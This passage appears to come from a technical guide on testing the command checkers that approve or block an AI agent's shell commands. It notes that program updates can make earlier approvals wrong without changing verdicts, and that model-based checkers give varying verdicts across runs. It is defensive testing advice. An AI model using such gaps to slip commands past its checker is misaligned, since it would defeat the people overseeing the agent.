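Shell and program updates are the easiest to overlook, because the checker's verdicts don't change. If a new version of `sort` gains an option that writes a file, a checker that approved the option will still approve it, and a suite that records only verdicts will still pass. The tester has to run the commands again to discover that the approval is now wrong. GitHub's rule for revalidating its tests, described earlier, doesn't cover new versions of Bash or of approved programs.

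Replacing the agent's language model doesn't change an ordinary checker's verdict on a given command, so the negative tests remain valid. But the new model may propose different commands, so the team should measure needless escalations again. If the checker is itself a language model, its verdict on the same command can vary from run to run. *Ajar* reports that its scores changed when the same defence was given the same questions again. Passing a test once is therefore weak evidence for this kind of checker, and the tester should repeat each test several times.
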